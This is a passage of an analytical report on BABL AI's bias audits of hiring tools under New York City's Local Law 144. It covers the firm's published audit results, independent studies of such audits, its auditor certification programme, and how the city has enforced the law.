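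Gem's AI Ranking uses a language model to score résumés against criteria that the recruiter sets. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) for this product reports a ratio of 0.927 for women and 0.834 for Black men, the lowest ratio it lists. Half of the fourteen combined groups, including Black women, have no ratio because each makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit criteria at that time required data from within a year of the test. Gem's data ran from December 2018 to September 2024, and the report doesn't explain how this met the requirement.

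HackerRank's image analysis system checks webcam pictures taken during a test for signs of cheating. In its 2024 audit, every group had a selection rate of 1.000, meaning the system flagged none of the test photographs. HackerRank said it sampled 100 images per category, but the results table lists at least 2,000 samples for every combined group. Because no one was flagged, the audit also shows little about who would be wrongly flagged under real conditions, such as poor lighting.

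All seven audits below ended in an overall pass:

| Product and year | Records used for gender | Lowest ratio by race/ethnicity | Lowest combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold Matching Model, 2023 | 16.2 million | 0.881 | 0.830 |
| HackerRank Image Analysis, 2024 | 28,000 test samples | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gem AI Ranking, 2024 | 11,849 | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Eightfold Matching Model, 2025 | 21.5 million | 0.957 | 0.907 |
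| Harver Soft Skills Platform, 2025 | 283,256 | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| Harver Platform, 2025 | 282 | 0.839 | 0.750 |
| Eightfold AI Interviewer, 2026 | 1,645 | 0.963 (synthetic) | 0.939 (synthetic) |

The counts in the Gem and Harver Platform audits add up, so the inconsistencies in the 2025 Matching Model report do not appear in all of the firm's work.

### An outside study of the audits

The best independent evidence comes from *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. They searched for every audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They copied the results into a single dataset and checked each entry by hand. BABL AI wrote 16% of the reports, or about seven. Only Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group wrote more, with 20%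 each.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all for race or combined groups, not for sex alone. The researchers don't break the figure down by auditor, so it is not a finding about BABL AI. They left HackerRank's two tools out of this analysis because being selected by those tools is bad for the candidate.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the lowest possible rate is *s*/(*a* + *x*) and the highest is (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The lowest rate occurs if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the highest occurs if they all belong to the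 group and it selected them all.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. For women in the 2025 Matching Model audit, the formula gives a possible scoring rate between 9% and 94%. With bounds this wide, the printed ratio establishes little about all the applications, though the bounds are not evidence that the model is biased.

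About 16% of the reports used test data. The researchers cite BABL AI's 2024 audit of HackerRank's image analysis, in which test data produced the same rate for every group. Another company's audit used randomly generated scores. The researchers question whether such results have "any relationship whatsoever" to a tool's effects in practice. BABL AI warned more mildly that the amount and quality of the HackerRank data were limited.

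The paper also criticises an unnamed auditor for declaring that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The two audits it cites are BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 reports on the Matching Model. The paper found no published audit by this auditor that recorded any failure, which fits BABL AI's stated procedure of drafting the report once the auditee has passed.

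They object only to verdicts reached without clear common rules. They recommend that auditors reach a determination under published guidelines, and that reports identify who is accountable for bias at the company. BABL AI already publishes its criteria and names the accountable party. Its reports therefore contain more on governance than many of its rivals' do, but they have the same weaknesses in the statistics the city requires.

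### How clients present a pass

A pass covers how the vendor tested and managed bias. In every report in the table, BABL AI says it does not certify the product as "bias-free". It also audits the product "as though" it were an AEDT, so the reports don't establish whether it is one.

Clients often claim more than the audits show. RippleMatch (2023), a recruitment platform for young job seekers, announced its result in a press release headed "RippleMatch Passes babl.ai Bias Audit Unanimously". On its website, RippleMatch says that the auditors used data from more than 170,000 applications and that it passed "with no exceptions". It also quotes the auditors as saying that their requirements go "significantly beyond" the law. This accurately describes the governance and risk criteria, but those criteria don't by themselves make the tool's scores fairer.

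Harver went further in its summary for the Soft Skills Platform, formerly pymetrics. It wrote that BABL AI's audit found that the assessments "meet the required standards for fairness", and that the findings show that the tools are "fair and unbiased". The same document contains BABL AI's full report, in which BABL AI states that the audit did not certify the model as bias-free.

The summary also labels any ratio between 0.9 and 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias" and treats 0.8 as a legal threshold, though Local Law 144 sets none. The platform selected 53.9% of 58,958 Asian applicants and 59.0% of 16,908 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.914, its lowest by race. With groups this large, a gap of five percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap may have a legitimate cause, such as a difference in the jobs people applied for, but a ratio above 0.9 does not establish that.

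## Auditor courses and the firm's place in the AI assurance industry

BABL AI's audits depend on its auditors' judgement, for example on whether a vendor chose a reasonable cut-off score. The firm trains those auditors itself and sells the same courses to the public. New York City's Local Law 144 does not require auditors to be trained, so the value of the firm's credential depends on how much clients and employers value it. Demand for the audits is also uncertain, because few employers have published one and the city has done little to make them do so.

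### The five courses

The programme has five courses, which BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists in this suggested order:

| Course | What students learn |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic Risk & Impact Assessments | Describe a system and its setting, identify the people it affects, and choose metrics for the risks to them |
| AI Governance & Risk Management | How organisations manage risk, the main voluntary frameworks, and laws such as the EU's AI Act |
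| Algorithms, AI, & Machine Learning | How developers build and train models, the vocabulary of large language models, and how to recognise basic Python code |
| Bias, Accuracy, & the Statistics of AI Testing | Sampling, uncertainty, hypothesis tests, performance metrics and validity |
| Algorithm Auditing & Assurance | Independence, suitable criteria, types of evidence, and the difference between limited and reasonable assurance |

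BABL AI estimates that each course takes about 30 hours, or 150 hours for all five. Students work through lectures, readings and quizzes at their own pace, and can ask Brown, the instructor, questions in live sessions. The firm also sells the courses separately and offers a short course on finding work in AI ethics consulting.

The risk course mainly teaches BABL AI's own framework, and its reading list includes the 2021 paper by Brown and colleagues. The statistics course covers standard errors, which a reader would need to judge the small samples in some of the firm's published audits. It also teaches "parameter-space thinking", in which the auditor compares the inputs a company tested with those its system will receive in use. For example, if a vendor tested a résumé screener on engineers and then sold it to hospitals that hire nurses, the auditor should notice that the tests didn't cover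 nurses.

According to the handbook, this course teaches non-technical auditors enough to communicate with technical specialists. A graduate with no experience in data science and bias testing would still need a colleague's help to judge a vendor's choice of "positive outcome".

### From certificate to certification

Anyone may take the courses. Students who watch all the lectures and score at least 70% on the quizzes receive a certificate for each course, and a professional certificate once they finish all five.

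To become a Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor, a student must also complete a capstone project, pass an exam and sign a code of ethics. The capstone combines exercises from the five courses and has a pass mark of 70%. Certified auditors must renew each year through a short exam, continuing education or both. On its sales page, BABL AI also lists an exit interview and asks for an undergraduate degree or equivalent coursework, though students can request a waiver.

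The exam has about 40 questions, some multiple choice and some short answer, and the firm supervises it over Zoom. One sample case in the handbook concerns software that matches résumés to job descriptions. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then scores each résumé by its cosine similarity to the job description:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

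Here *a* is the vector for the résumé and *b* is the vector for the job description. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the closer the score is to 1 and the higher the applicant ranks.

In the case, the company reports selection rates of 40% for men and 30% for women. One question is about the women's impact ratio, and the options are 0.43, 0.75, 1.33 and 0.57. The answer is 0.75, which is 30% divided by 40%. The wrong options come from inverting that fraction or dividing one of the rates by the sum of both.

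That is simple arithmetic, and the next question is a better test of an auditor. Nobody has used the tool to hire yet, so the company has only rankings. Students must identify what the company assumed to calculate a selection rate from them. It assumed that employers always select the candidates above some cut-off, and a different cut-off could change the ratio.

In a short-answer question, students explain how the software might discriminate, against whom, and by what mechanism. A student could answer that the language model learned to associate engineering with men, so a résumé that mentions a women's chess club scores lower for an engineering job. The student must then propose a test, such as submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in that line and comparing how many of each version the software selects.

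### What the certification is worth

BABL AI writes the courses, sets the exam, issues the certification and employs auditors. In its handbook, it describes the certification as primarily a way to ensure that its own auditors have the knowledge and skills to join its audit teams. It offers the exam to other students only "under some circumstances". On the newer *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* page, however, it promises certification to anyone who completes the requirements.

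A firm that sells a course has a reason to pass its students, since failures are bad for sales. BABL AI also has a reason to be strict with graduates it hires, because a weak auditor could damage its own work, but this reason applies much less to graduates who work elsewhere. The programme page quotes eight graduates, all enthusiastic, including people at ING Bank and Target. It gives no pass rate or total number of graduates, and a firm chooses its own testimonials, so the quotes are little help in judging the course's standard.

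The firm's descriptions of what graduates can do also conflict. The handbook describes the training as a foundation for entry-level auditors, who should work under a more experienced auditor at a firm with a mature quality management system. BABL AI's digital badge page, *Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor*, rates the certification "Advanced" and presents graduates as "prepared to lead in AI audit and assurance". The handbook's description is more believable, given that certification requires 150 hours of study, a project and one exam. A client should ask a badge holder how many audits they have worked on.

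The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a credential for a related job, the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Its *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training* has eight video modules, equivalent to 13 hours of live teaching, and costs $1,195, or $995 for members. The IAPP designed it for people who manage AI risks inside an organisation, so it covers laws and governance rather than audit evidence. BABL AI's programme is much longer and closer to an auditor's work. BABL AI is not unusual in selling training for its own credential, since the IAPP does the same. But the IAPP is a membership association, whereas BABL AI competes for audits with other firms whose staff might want its certification.

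### ForHumanity and the auditors' association

Two outside organisations could make the credential more independent, but Brown has a role in both. The first is ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on standards for auditing AI. BABL AI's students must sign ForHumanity's code of ethics for certified auditors before they can be certified. It helps that BABL AI did not write the code, but Brown is a fellow of ForHumanity and sits on its board, according to his BABL AI biography. The biography also says he was on the University of Iowa's faculty "until recently", so he appears to have left his teaching post there.

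The second is the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association* (Werner, 2023), published that December, names Brown as a co-founder and dates the association's founding to a conference in Barcelona in November 2022. Other founding members include Cathy O'Neil, Rumman Chowdhury and Gemma Galdón, founder of the rival audit company Eticas. The association planned to define standards for audits and develop certifications for auditors.

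Clients can look for a lenient auditor, and BABL AI cannot fix this problem alone. A shared certification would make lenient auditors harder to find if every auditor had to meet the same standard. As of October 2024, the association was still developing its code of conduct. BABL AI intended to adopt that code eventually, and in the meantime used ForHumanity's code and the international code of ethics for accountants.

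Competitors also disagree about how much of an audit needs an expert. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to automate compliance with Local Law 144. The ratios the law requires are simple divisions, so software can calculate them easily once it has the data. For BABL AI's governance and risk criteria, people still have to read documents and conduct interviews.

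### How few employers published an audit

The early evidence on demand comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of employers' websites. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the sites as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking for a bias audit and for the notice that employers must give candidates.

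| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The real figures were probably somewhat higher, because some audits were hard to find and the students, who did not apply for jobs, could not see notices that employers send to applicants. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and those companies may not be typical of the city's employers.

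The study cannot show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no AEDT, uses one in a way the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is a legal way to avoid the audit.

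Gerchick and colleagues found audits published by November 2024 for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They identified 11 auditors, who averaged four reports each over 16 months. BABL AI, the third largest, wrote about seven. Audits are due every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

These figures understate the amount of audit work, because one vendor's audit can serve many employers and some clients never publish the results. Still, they show that being third in this market is a modest achievement, and they help explain why BABL AI aims its courses at people who work with the EU's AI Act and international standards as well as at hiring specialists.

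### Clients who pay for an audit and hide it

Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the city's rule and interviewed people who work in the audit industry. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, industry lobbying helped shape the law's definition of an AEDT. Auditors complained of trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that such loosely written rules would let bad actors choose whatever figures suited them.

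BABL AI can get data more easily because its client is usually the vendor, which holds the records. An auditor working for an employer may have to request them from a vendor that has no obligation to provide them. The drawback of working for the vendor is that it also controls what the auditor sees.

The interviews also cast doubt on the published results. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the industry told Groves and colleagues that many AEDTs, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

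An employer's lawyer might well recommend keeping a poor audit result private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a low published ratio would help the plaintiff. Interviews cannot establish how often employers withhold results. But if the worst results tend to stay private, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are, whichever firm did the auditing.

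### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

An employer that hides an audit, or never buys one, takes a risk only if the city might catch it. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

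DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so DCWP could not have found employers that had posted nothing.

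Six months before the comptroller's report, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. She also said the department had not received a significant number of complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, given what happened to the test calls and because most candidates cannot tell whether the law covers the software that scored them.

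DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the city's technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and told the comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

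Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. Their account is more useful on the refusals, which are bad for auditors because an employer that has published nothing and drawn no complaints still faces little risk.

If inspectors reviewed published audits more thoroughly, BABL AI's clients would have evidence on governance and risk to show them, which a bare table of ratios does not provide. But inspectors might also object to some calculations, such as the treatment of median scores in Eightfold's AI Interviewer audit.

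### Enforcement under a new commissioner

DCWP has become more aggressive since Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases. The department won a judgment, including more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees, and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery companies over workers' pay. None of the cases on the April list was brought under Local Law 144.

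The department has also begun to receive the resources that Mayuga lacked. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. In a speech last autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is one of those laws, so enforcing it would not require a new vote.

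The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including AEDTs, affect employees, though the study does not itself create work for bias auditors.

WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use and to prepare their records before DCWP contacts them. Law firms also benefit from such warnings. An employer that follows this advice will find out which of its tools need an audit, and that could bring auditors new clients even before the city fines anyone.
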